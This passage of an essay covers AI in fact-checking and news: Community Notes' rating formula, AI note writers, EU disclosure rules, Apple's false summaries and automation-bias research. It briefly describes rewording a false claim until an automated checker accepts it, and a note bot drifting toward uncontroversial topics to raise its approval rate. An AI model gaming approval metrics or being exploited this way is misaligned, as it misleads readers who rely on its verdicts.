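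Althea would be useful for an urgent false claim about a medicine, where an immediate correction may be all that matters. A school or newsroom that wants people to get better at judging claims would need something else, possibly practice without an AI verdict.

The immediate benefit also depends on the AI giving a correct and definite verdict. In an older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an LLM identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the LLM wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. An answer of "not enough evidence" may therefore still influence readers.

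### What fact-checkers delegate and what they keep

Fact-checkers have delegated much of the search for claims to automated systems. Andy Dudfield, who leads Full Fact's AI work, told Computing that the charity's models had found the claims behind 25 per cent of the fact-checks that Africa Check published (*Scaling up fact checking*). That is a substantial share, but Africa Check found most of its subjects in other ways. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used Full Fact's tools.

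People at Full Fact still investigate claims, ask whoever made them to respond, and write and edit the articles. In one case, the software flagged a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker alerted the study's author, who corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which also published a correction. Software could have drafted the message, but the author was answering a named organisation that would have to defend its criticism.

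Full Fact also delegates something close to a verdict when it uses software to find repeats of claims it has already checked. An early version often confused different people or places, so engineers added a component that compares names. Dates can also cause false matches, since a figure that was wrong last year may be right this year. If a fact-checker sent an MP a complaint without checking the match, they would be applying an old verdict to a claim that nobody had judged.

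Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checker, has a chatbot, Fátima, that answers readers' questions, and is developing a tool to fact-check live coverage. Readers get immediate answers from Fátima, but an editor can hardly approve each one before they see it.

Open access to automated checkers also makes abuse easier. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026) warn in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* that someone could reword a false claim until a checker accepts it, then post the verdict as an endorsement. If a system wrongly accepted a false claim 5 per cent of the time, and each new wording were an independent attempt, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

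In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several chatbots about the claims it was checking, shortly before publishing its own articles. Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrongly identified an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as showing a real arson attack in London. Full Fact concluded that people could not rely on LLMs as a foolproof way to check claims, especially when news is breaking. That seems right, though a fair comparison with human fact-checkers would also count their errors on the same claims.

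Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own tools, and Full Fact sells licences for its software. Still, their caution about automated verdicts means forgoing a cheap option at a time when fact-checkers are losing funding. Nyariki reports that Google has withdrawn more than £1 million a year in funding from Full Fact, and that Meta's decision to end its US fact-checking programme forced several organisations to cut back. With the AFP skill, GPT-4o-mini cost $0.0043 per claim, so it could have judged 30,000 claims for about $129. At the accuracy it achieved on AVeriTeC, roughly 7,700 of those verdicts would have been wrong.

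## Community Notes and notes written by AI

Full Fact's staff choose which claims to check, and the charity has to defend each verdict. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections to other people's posts, called Community Notes, and rate each other's notes. A bridging algorithm then uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees, favouring those rated well by people who usually disagree with each other. Since 2025, AI systems have also written some of the notes.

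X publishes all notes, including those it doesn't show, so researchers can study what this filter rejects, which they can't do for Fact Genie or Alaska News.

### Who writes and who rates

Twitter started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. New contributors can only rate notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), they can write notes once their rating score reaches 5. The score goes up when their rating matches a note's eventual status and down when it doesn't. Newcomers therefore have to learn to predict which notes other people will agree on, and those aren't always the correct ones.

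*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, *Science Advances*, July 2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. About 1.15 million people had rated at least one note, and 405,000 contributors had earned the right to write notes. One per cent of those 405,000 had written 31.2 per cent of the notes. Users without that right can only request a note. Of the posts for which at least five people requested one, 17.1 per cent ended up with a note on display.

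### What the formula rewards

X turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Its software then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once, using the equation

predicted rating = μ + iᵣ + iₙ + fᵣ × fₙ

Here μ is the global mean, a baseline for every rating. The rater's intercept, iᵣ, is higher for people who rate generously. The viewpoint factors of the rater and the note are fᵣ and fₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note's intercept, iₙ, measures how highly the note is rated after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. X shows the notes with the highest intercepts.

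The software infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without data on who is on the left or the right. In the United States, the inferred viewpoints look very much like party divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor on one side of zero, and 94.6 per cent of notes on posts by Democratic members had a factor on the other.

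A small invented example shows how the equation separates agreement from popularity. Suppose the global mean is 0.5, every rater is equally generous (iᵣ = 0), and there are two camps, with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a note 1, and everyone in the second rates it 0. Then

0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 1
0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

Adding the two lines gives iₙ = 0, and subtracting them gives fₙ = 0.5. The equation attributes the whole difference in ratings to viewpoint, so iₙ is 0 even though one camp rated the note highly. If both camps give a second note an average rating of 0.95, then iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0.

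X's documentation has long given an intercept of 0.40 as the basic cut-off for displaying a note, though X can change the number and also applies other tests. The second note would be well above that cut-off.

In this example, the intercept is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.5, regardless of the camps' sizes. If the first camp had 900 raters and the second had 100, nine out of ten people would like the first note, but its intercept would still be 0. A large camp therefore can't get its favourite notes approved through numbers alone, and a small camp can block them. Even if everyone in one camp rated a note 1, it would need an average of 0.8 from the other camp to reach 0.40.

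The real system penalises large values, especially for intercepts, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint factors as far as possible before giving a note any credit. A separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. X decides how strong the penalties are and where to put the cut-off, so the company sets a standard even though volunteers do all the rating.

Nothing in the equation refers to evidence. A false note that both camps liked would get the same 0.45 as a true one.

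### AI systems join the writers

On 1 July 2025 X announced that outside developers could connect their own AI note writers to Community Notes. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found the first of these notes in the public data for September 2025. The AI accounts wrote 93 notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026.

That month X was also testing collaborative notes, which use its own AI. According to Social Media Today, a user requests a note, the AI drafts it, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. In both arrangements AI drafts the note, but people from different camps must still rate it well before the public sees it. This is the third of the four steps of delegation, in which a system proposes and people review, except that no single reviewer can approve or stop a note.

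Purnell compared AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. He works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that uses the study to argue against European-style rules on content moderation, but the figures come from X's public data, so others can check them.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Political notes shown | 15.8% | 5.7% |
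| Rated helpful, among notes that got a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

Part of the gap in the second row arises because human contributors can also write notes arguing that a post is fine as it stands, which X never displays. These make up 17.6 per cent of the human notes and none of the AI notes, because X's developer API doesn't allow them. Excluding them raises the human rate to at most 10.9 per cent.

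The AI writers also chose different posts. Human contributors spend a lot of time flagging cryptocurrency scams, which the AI writers mostly leave alone. The AI writers say far more often that an image or video is fake or altered. The 18.0 per cent therefore reflects their choice of posts as well as their writing. A fairer test would compare notes from both groups on the same posts.

The 88.8 per cent figure covers only the fifth of AI notes that reached a verdict, so it does not measure the accuracy of AI notes as a whole. The rest had too few ratings or support from only one side. The figure therefore excludes many of the notes on bitterly disputed subjects, where good judgement is most valuable.

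The AI notes still did well after these corrections. Raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if an AI had written it (21.2 per cent of unfavourable ratings, against 33.3 per cent for human notes). Notes need approval from both camps, so a neutral tone should help, and LLMs are good at producing one.

The most common fault raters found with AI notes was that nobody needed them. Raters gave this reason in half of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. Purnell takes this as a sign that AI writers are worse at judging whether a post needs correcting. The evidence for that is weak, because AI notes got fewer unfavourable ratings overall. Raters chose "not needed" in about 16 per cent of all ratings of AI notes and 15 per cent of those of human notes.

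AI didn't speed up the verdicts either. It can draft a note in seconds, but the draft then waits about six hours for people to rate it, like any other note.

A proposed note can do harm even if it is never approved. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a tweet that has since disappeared.

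### Zero votes out of 24,000

Los Angeles held the first round of its mayoral election on 2 June 2026. The next night, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger, had received none of them. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed had updated one group of candidates, including Mayor Karen Bass, sixty seconds before another group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass's 12,850.

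This political rumour was unusually easy to check. The county had published the results, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration appointee, reviewed the official records and said the claim was false.

DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total, and X displayed none of the 60 notes. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, including 13 written by AI bots, and eight others argued that it was true.

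The notes had plenty of ratings, but NoteTracker, a tool from Toronto Metropolitan University that separates notes with too few ratings from those on which raters are deadlocked, classed nearly all of them as having no consensus. X labels such notes "Needs More Ratings", which can be misleading, since another hundred ratings split along the same lines would not change their status.

In the earlier example, suppose one camp gave a correct note an average of 0.95 and the other gave it 0.3. Its intercept would be 0.125, well short of 0.40. DiResta thinks people with a strong partisan reason to believe a rumour may in effect be able to veto its correction. A "no consensus" result does not show why raters disagreed, but with evidence this clear it is hard to think of a better explanation than partisanship.

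X's collaborative AI made a mistake when drafting a note on one of the original viral posts. It wrote that the results showed a batch in which Pratt received no additional votes while others did. It had correctly confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but it didn't address the disputed question of whether votes had gone missing. The draft later improved as better information appeared, and the rule that blocked the 51 corrections also kept the bad version from reaching the public.

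### An election bot writes about body odour

The researcher who examined the Los Angeles notes has since built an AI note writer for the midterm elections of November 2026. It monitors requests about US elections and searches for evidence. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check each other's drafts. She approves each note before it goes to the raters.

Finding evidence has been harder than she expected. Every note needs a link to a source, but state and local government websites and social media platforms often block automated visitors. An election official may have explained an incident hours ago in a public Facebook post that the bot can't read. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the explanation, even though the AI was supposed to make up for their slowness.

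Accurate notes are often not approved either. The bot wrote one about a false story that a politician had been in a mental institution, and it received five ratings. Other contributors had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts about him, and about 2 per cent had been approved when she checked.

X restricts how many notes a contributor can write if too few of their notes reach helpful status. A bot that writes only about elections is therefore likely to be allowed fewer notes, however accurate it is. Her bot started writing about health so that it could write more. Its notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, did well, but those saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer got a very hostile response.

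The formula therefore influences what people and bots write as well as what X displays. Writers who want to continue have a reason to look for claims that nobody cares enough to defend. A newspaper would get much the same result if it allowed reporters fewer articles after their last ones annoyed either party. One builder's experience can't show how common this is among AI writers, but a developer who trained a bot to maximise its approval rate would probably push it in the same direction unintentionally.

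### Counting missing corrections

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether election notes in general have trouble getting through. They used keywords to pick out the notes about four elections, then compared them with all notes from the same weeks, from a month before each vote to a week after it. These are the percentages that reached the public:

| Election | Election notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|
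| United States, 2024 | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| France, 2024 | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6 | 11.9 |

Notes about scams and impersonation did far better, at 39 per cent. The researchers also compared the software's viewpoint factor with the politicians users follow, and found that it matched the main political divide in all 13 countries studied. So the formula was working as X intended. It tested for agreement across that divide, and on the most divisive subjects there was often none.

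The table doesn't show how many of the election notes that weren't displayed were accurate. Partisans may write more bad notes during a campaign, in which case a lower rate of display would be good. Studies that start with false posts avoid this problem. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election and found that 209 of them (74 per cent) displayed no accurate note, as Fortune (2024) reported.

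NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a similar count on 21 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), NewsGuard matched 189 posts on X to 27 false claims about the midterms that it had already debunked. Thirteen of the posts had a note and the other 176 did not.

That makes 93.1 per cent of posts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard itself as calling it 93.1 per cent of false claims, a different quantity because many posts can repeat one claim.

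The count could also overstate the failure a little, because it includes only posts that are still up, and people often delete a post after a note appears on it. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 33.4 per cent of posts with a displayed note had gone by the time they looked, against 15.1 per cent of posts whose proposed notes had not succeeded. If the same rates applied to NewsGuard's sample, the share of posts that originally had a displayed note would still be very low, at about 8.6 per cent instead of 6.9.

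### Meta and the Oversight Board

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with community notes, whose rating system is based on X's published code. Under the old programme, outside organisations judged whether posts were true. Meta now tells its users, "The community writes and decides, not Meta or fact-checkers". Meta doesn't plan to let AI systems submit notes, although people may use AI to help write them.

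A note also has less effect on a post than a fact-checker's verdict did. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that Meta could reduce a post's reach when a fact-checker had rated it false, but doesn't do so when a post gets a note.

Critics of the change often compare the about 900 notes Meta published in the United States in the first six months with the about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union that it put fact-checkers' labels on over a similar period. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, says the comparison makes the 900 look even less impressive.

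The two numbers measure different things. The 900 counts separate notes in a programme that had just started in one country, while the 35 million counts labelled posts in 27 countries under a programme that had run for years. A single fact-check can also put labels on many copies of the same claim. If each had covered 1,000 posts, 35 million labels would have needed 35,000 fact-checks. A fair comparison would measure how many people saw the same false claims, in the same country, with a correction attached. Even without a comparison, 900 is a low number. Meta has said that it publishes about 6 per cent of proposed notes, so contributors had probably written around 15,000.

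Before taking the system abroad, Meta asked the Oversight Board, the panel that reviews its content decisions, which countries it should leave out. In its opinion of 26 March 2026, *Community Notes*, the board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also recommended leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and leaving out repressive countries until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities. It said notes should not start before or during a major vote where elections are at serious risk and Meta's safeguards are inadequate.

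Speed is one reason for the advice about crises. The Decoder recounts the board's example of the riots that followed the 2024 killings in Southport, England. Five accounts spreading false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and one of those posts received a note.

The board's most original objection to the single viewpoint factor is that two large groups may disagree about nearly everything and still share a prejudice against a minority, so a note that appeals to that prejudice can win support from both. In the earlier example, this would happen if both camps gave an average of 0.95 to a false note about a religious minority. If members of the minority make up 5 per cent of the raters, have a viewpoint factor of 0 because they belong to neither camp, and all rate the note 0, the average rating is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The intercept is then just over 0.40, and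 X would publish the note. A group of South Asian organisations gave the board evidence that something like this happens in India, where religion, caste and language, as well as party, divide people.

The board expressed "serious doubts" about whether notes could deal with harmful misinformation, but said they could improve online discussion if Meta provided enough scale, speed and safeguards. It didn't evaluate how well notes worked in the United States, and Meta hadn't asked it to compare them with fact-checking. Several organisations have nevertheless described the board's opinion as a verdict in favour of fact-checkers. The European network of fact-checkers, EFCSN (2026), said the board had found notes inadequate as a standalone solution. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers there.

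### Trust in return for silence

Defenders of notes can accept most of these numbers and still argue that a correction is useless if the people who need it don't believe it, and that many of those people don't believe professional fact-checkers. A note shows that people from both camps approved it, which is evidence no newsroom can supply. Research cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti supports this argument. Readers trusted notes more than warnings from experts, were less likely to share a post once it had a note, and were less likely to resist the correction.

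Mündges answers that "Facts do not require a consensus vote to be accurate". This is true, but it doesn't address the defenders' point about trust, which is that consensus makes a correction persuasive.

A better objection to Community Notes is that they cover too few false posts. The effect of a correction system depends on how often corrections appear and how many readers each one convinces. Notes appeared on 6.9 per cent of false election posts. If expert labels covered a hypothetical 20 per cent, they would do as much good even if each label convinced only about a third as many readers. Nobody seems to have measured both coverage and persuasiveness for the same claims.

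X could show more notes by lowering the cut-off, but it might then lose the trust that made them worth showing.

Some volunteers also rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. In the United States, 21.3 per cent of notes that cited a professional fact-check reached the public, a higher share than for notes overall. The figure was 26.9 per cent when the software placed the note's author on the right, and 17.6 per cent when it placed the author on the left. Perhaps a fact-check is more persuasive when the person citing it is from a camp that tends to distrust fact-checkers. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, contributors and AI writers will have fewer to cite.

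### Can agreement replace a public-interest standard?

A public-interest judgement about a false post requires deciding whether the falsehood matters enough to correct, and the bridging formula has no term for this. It scores a note on body odour the same way as a note on where to vote, and the first will usually score higher because nobody has a stake in the answer. Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* makes the related point that fact-checkers, unlike the notes systems of X and Meta, concentrate on the most harmful claims.

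Importance enters the system through people's choices rather than through the formula. Users request notes on posts that bother them, and volunteers write about what they care about. Their interests may well lead them to important subjects, since about 65 per cent of the posts that attract notes are political. But the formula makes notes on those subjects less likely to be shown, because people often disagree about the subjects they care about most.

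Community Notes is a particularly poor substitute for watchdog judgement, because a watchdog must be able to examine people without their supporters' agreement. A politician with a loyal following has many people ready to rate any correction as unhelpful, while an unknown crank has none. Among posts for which contributors had proposed a note, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that one was displayed on 3 per cent of those by Elon Musk, X's owner, and on less than 0.1 per cent of those by Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The share was much higher for parody and conspiracy accounts. Critics of Musk and Harris no doubt proposed many bad notes, which would explain some of the difference.

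When the camps disagree about a note, the post stays up without one. This favours whoever made the claim, though it may look neutral, because only the correction needs anyone's agreement to appear. The system's designers chose this default, and they could defend it by arguing that wrong corrections from a platform do more damage than missing ones. That is probably true for a joke or an opinion, but probably not for a false claim about where people can vote.

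Agreement seems much better suited to the narrower job of testing whether a note is propaganda. If people from both camps find a note clear, fair and well sourced, that is good evidence that it isn't, and fact-checkers could test their own work this way. Someone else would have to decide which claims are worth checking. Mündges proposes a "fast lane" that would let certified fact-checkers' notes appear without waiting for a vote. This would help in a riot or on election day, but readers might come to see those notes as ordinary fact-checks and trust them only as much.

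X could also tell readers when contributors have proposed several well-sourced notes but cannot agree on them. People looking at the Pratt screenshot would then at least have known that somebody disputed it and where to find the county's figures. But partisans would quickly learn to trigger the same warning on true posts by submitting notes in bulk, which AI makes very easy, so X would need a way to tell real disputes from manufactured ones.

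## Who answers for the decision: human review and editorial responsibility

When raters on X cannot agree about a Community Note, the note stays hidden and no individual has to explain why. The European Union, by contrast, lets publishers leave AI-written news unlabelled only if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Many newsrooms already promise human review, but its value depends on what reviewers have the time and power to do.

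### What the EU rule covers

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if the text meets the conditions on human review and editorial responsibility, or if the law authorises the use of AI to fight crime.

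According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the transparency duty falls on whoever decides to use the system and how, so a newspaper has to comply, not the journalists it employs. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. It must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter of public interest, which is one that is relevant to society at large and merits public debate or scrutiny, from local politics to consumer safety. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision meets all these conditions, while a fantasy novel does not.

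The Commission adds that matters of public interest can change over time and across contexts, which is also the first premise of the argument for human direction. But the law uses public interest only to determine which text may need a label, not whether a story deserved publication. An AI-written report on a council's stationery contract falls under the rule as much as one on contaminated water.

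The rule also does not cover software that chooses stories without writing them. If a reporter writes about a press release that a filter picked out, the article needs no label, because AI produced none of its text.

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Text published before that date needs no label, but text generated before it and published later does. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, but the only transparency duty it gave extra time for was Article 50(2), which requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. Suppliers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

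Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a local news site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

### What counts as review

Under the Commission's standard, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. The alternative, editorial control, means that a responsible editor exercises real authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. Grammar correction, a check by a second AI system, and quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content do not meet the standard.

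The review also has to cover the final version, so the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* describes Mantis Scribe, a tool the British publisher Reach uses to rewrite one story for several local sites. An EU publisher with a similar tool would have to review each version or label it, even if an editor had approved the original. An EU site that worked like Alaska News would have to label any stories it published before an editor had read them, even if an editor checked them the next morning.

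The other condition is that a person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and the Commission says their contact details should be easy to find. The reviewer and the responsible party can be different. In one of the Commission's examples, an editor-in-chief controls an article and the newspaper's publishing company is responsible for it.

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law on media services, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over selecting and organising what a service publishes. The Commission wants the same term in the AI Act interpreted in line with existing media law. A publisher that can't find out why its software chose certain stories arguably lacks effective control over selection, and this is the closest the AI Act's rule comes to public-interest judgement. The Commission's guidelines don't say how much selection a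 publisher can delegate before it loses that control.

In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and outline the staff and measures they use to review text before publication. But the code does not require anyone to document individual reviews. An authority checking whether an editor read a particular article may therefore find only a general policy, which does not count as review under the guidelines.

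This leniency exists partly because logging every review would take up time in small newsrooms, and partly because a careless log could expose confidential sources. But without any record, publishers will struggle to prove that a review took place, and dishonest ones can claim reviews that never happened.

Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI strategy at Czech Television, took part in the working groups for the code and doubts that the exception will work well. She says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets", the extracts that show where an AI system found its information. Someone who skips them can still read the whole article and feel they have reviewed it.

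### A false headline under the BBC's name

The EU rule assumes that one organisation controls the text and can answer for it. Apple's summaries of news alerts did not fit that assumption. In December 2024, the iPhone update iOS 18.2 introduced a feature worldwide that combined several notifications from one app into a short summary. T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* quotes a BBC headline about an "angry outburst" outside court by Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering an insurance executive. Apple's summary said that Mangione had shot himself.

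He was alive and in prison. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reported that the BBC complained and that the campaign group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted a similar mistake with a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The summary said that he had been arrested.

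The BBC's name appeared on the alert, but its editors had not written the false sentence and couldn't correct it on readers' phones. Apple controlled the software, but its staff had probably not seen the sentence either. Willison believed that a small model on each phone wrote the summaries. If so, there was no central list for an editor to approve, and the wording could depend on which alerts arrived together.

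Willison concluded that nobody should use an LLM to summarize headlines without human review. People can't feasibly review summaries generated on millions of separate phones, so following this rule would mean not generating them. Apple could have shown news headlines unchanged, since journalists had already written them to be short, or let publishers opt out.

Apple did not respond to the BBC's December complaint until January, according to Ammon News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, a copy of the BBC's own report. Apple first promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, then suspended them for news apps later that month after more criticism.

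The summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users had to choose whether to turn them on for news, and saw a red warning that summarising might change a headline's meaning and that they should verify the information. They could also report a bad summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The finished version kept news summaries, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

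Warning readers is more honest than saying nothing, but it leaves them responsible for checking. They have to open the article to verify a summary, and they have little reason to do so when a false headline is plausible. The BBC still can't approve the wording. Article 50(4) would probably not help the BBC, because the Commission's guidelines exclude a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, and Apple's summaries also appear to one person at a time.

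Other publishers worry about the same arrangement. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at *Der Spiegel*, described to the Reuters Institute how outside systems break up the magazine's journalism, reassemble it and attach its name to the result. The US fact-checker Factchequeado had more control over its chatbot for Spanish-speaking migrants because it was buying the system and could negotiate regular automated tests with the supplier. It also runs its own tests every two weeks. The BBC had no comparable way to test Apple's feature before the alerts went out.

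### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a general version of Apple's problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumed that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. In those cases, neither can fairly be held responsible, and the machine isn't a person we can blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover everything they do.

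Nobody at Apple intended or predicted the sentence about Mangione. But Apple could predict that a system summarising huge numbers of headlines would get some wrong, and it chose to release the system anyway. Matthias's argument is much more convincing about the particular error than about Apple's decision to accept that risk.

Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ways we hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with such cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci were less dismissive in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They distinguished between blame for a wrong, the duty to explain it to those affected, the duty of public bodies to account for themselves, and the duty to prevent future harm. It may be unfair to blame an engineer for one bad summary but reasonable to expect the company to explain it and prevent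 another. The EU's requirement of editorial responsibility is similar, because someone accepts the duty before anything goes wrong.

Accepting responsibility in advance can create a different injustice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that an operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

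One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the controls. Public discussion concentrated on the crew, whose mistakes were real, but years of automation had given pilots little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

Matthias feared that nobody would be held responsible, while Elish feared that the wrong person would be. Both could happen after the same mistake. Suppose AI writes a false story about a teacher, an editor approves it after reading it for a minute, and the newspaper dismisses the editor. The editor has been punished, but whoever decided that a minute was enough may not even have to explain why.

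Elish's idea can also become an excuse. An editor is negligent if they had an hour, the original documents and the power to stop the story, but approved it unread. Investigators would need to know what the editor could have done before deciding whether the blame was fair.

### Whom the human reviewer serves

In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, Agnes Stenbom Swedling applies Elish's warning to news. She founded a research lab at the Nordic media group Schibsted and is writing a doctorate on AI in journalism. She argues that human oversight cannot keep up as systems become more complex or produce different content for each reader, and that journalists may then remain mainly as "liability bearers" who take the blame.

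She imagines two ways of covering company earnings. In the first, AI agents collect the filings, write articles and publish them immediately, and journalists are there mainly in case something goes wrong. In the second, agents write basic reports and flag unusual patterns, while reporters decide what matters, conduct interviews and investigate further. The second is a better use of reporters, but she doesn't explain who checks the basic reports, so some journalists may still be there mainly to take responsibility for the agents' errors.

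Her essay begins with a criticism by David Caswell, a consultant who has led news product work at the BBC. In *On the cusp of abundance?*, Caswell accuses the news industry of putting the importance of journalists above the wants and needs of citizens. He thinks its gloomy predictions about AI are paternalistic because they assume that people can't judge which information is good for them.

To show what people might want, Caswell imagines a billionaire who hires about 200 reporters and editors to work for nobody else. One covers the town where the billionaire grew up, and others follow local building permits, health research and elections. He thinks AI agents could eventually give hundreds of millions of people something similar.

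Stenbom Swedling accepts much of this. She agrees that the industry lacks imagination, and she rejects a return to journalism without AI because it might serve only wealthy readers. Caswell's charge is also a fair challenge to newsrooms that insist on human review. Where the alternative is no coverage, as Chua argues is the case for Alaska News, requiring human review may protect a newsroom's reputation more than it helps residents.

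But Caswell's billionaire also hires an editor-in-chief to make sure the news is accurate. That editor answers to a single reader, who can fire them. A detective wrongly accused of corruption in a private bulletin isn't a customer and may never see the accusation. Millions of such bulletins could contain different errors about the same person, with no shared text to correct. Human review can protect people like the detective if it catches mistakes, whatever it does for journalists' status.

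### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Researchers have studied automation bias mostly in aviation and medicine. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that warned them of events and recommended responses, usually correctly. When it failed to mention an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. When it recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

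Professionals make similar mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with a suggestion for each that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. These are the percentages that the radiologists classified correctly:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
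|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review of earlier studies, *Automation Bias* (2012), found a smaller average effect, with incorrect advice raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

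In three more recent studies of generative AI, summarised by the Reuters Institute, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School found that people adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong. The studies had 1,372 participants. Using the AI also made people more confident, whether or not it was right. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

None of these participants was editing news, and a suspicious editor with the source open might do much better. But a newsroom can still expect both kinds of error seen in the flight task. Editors may approve a false sentence or fail to notice that a summary has left out the most important fact. The second kind is probably harder to catch, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

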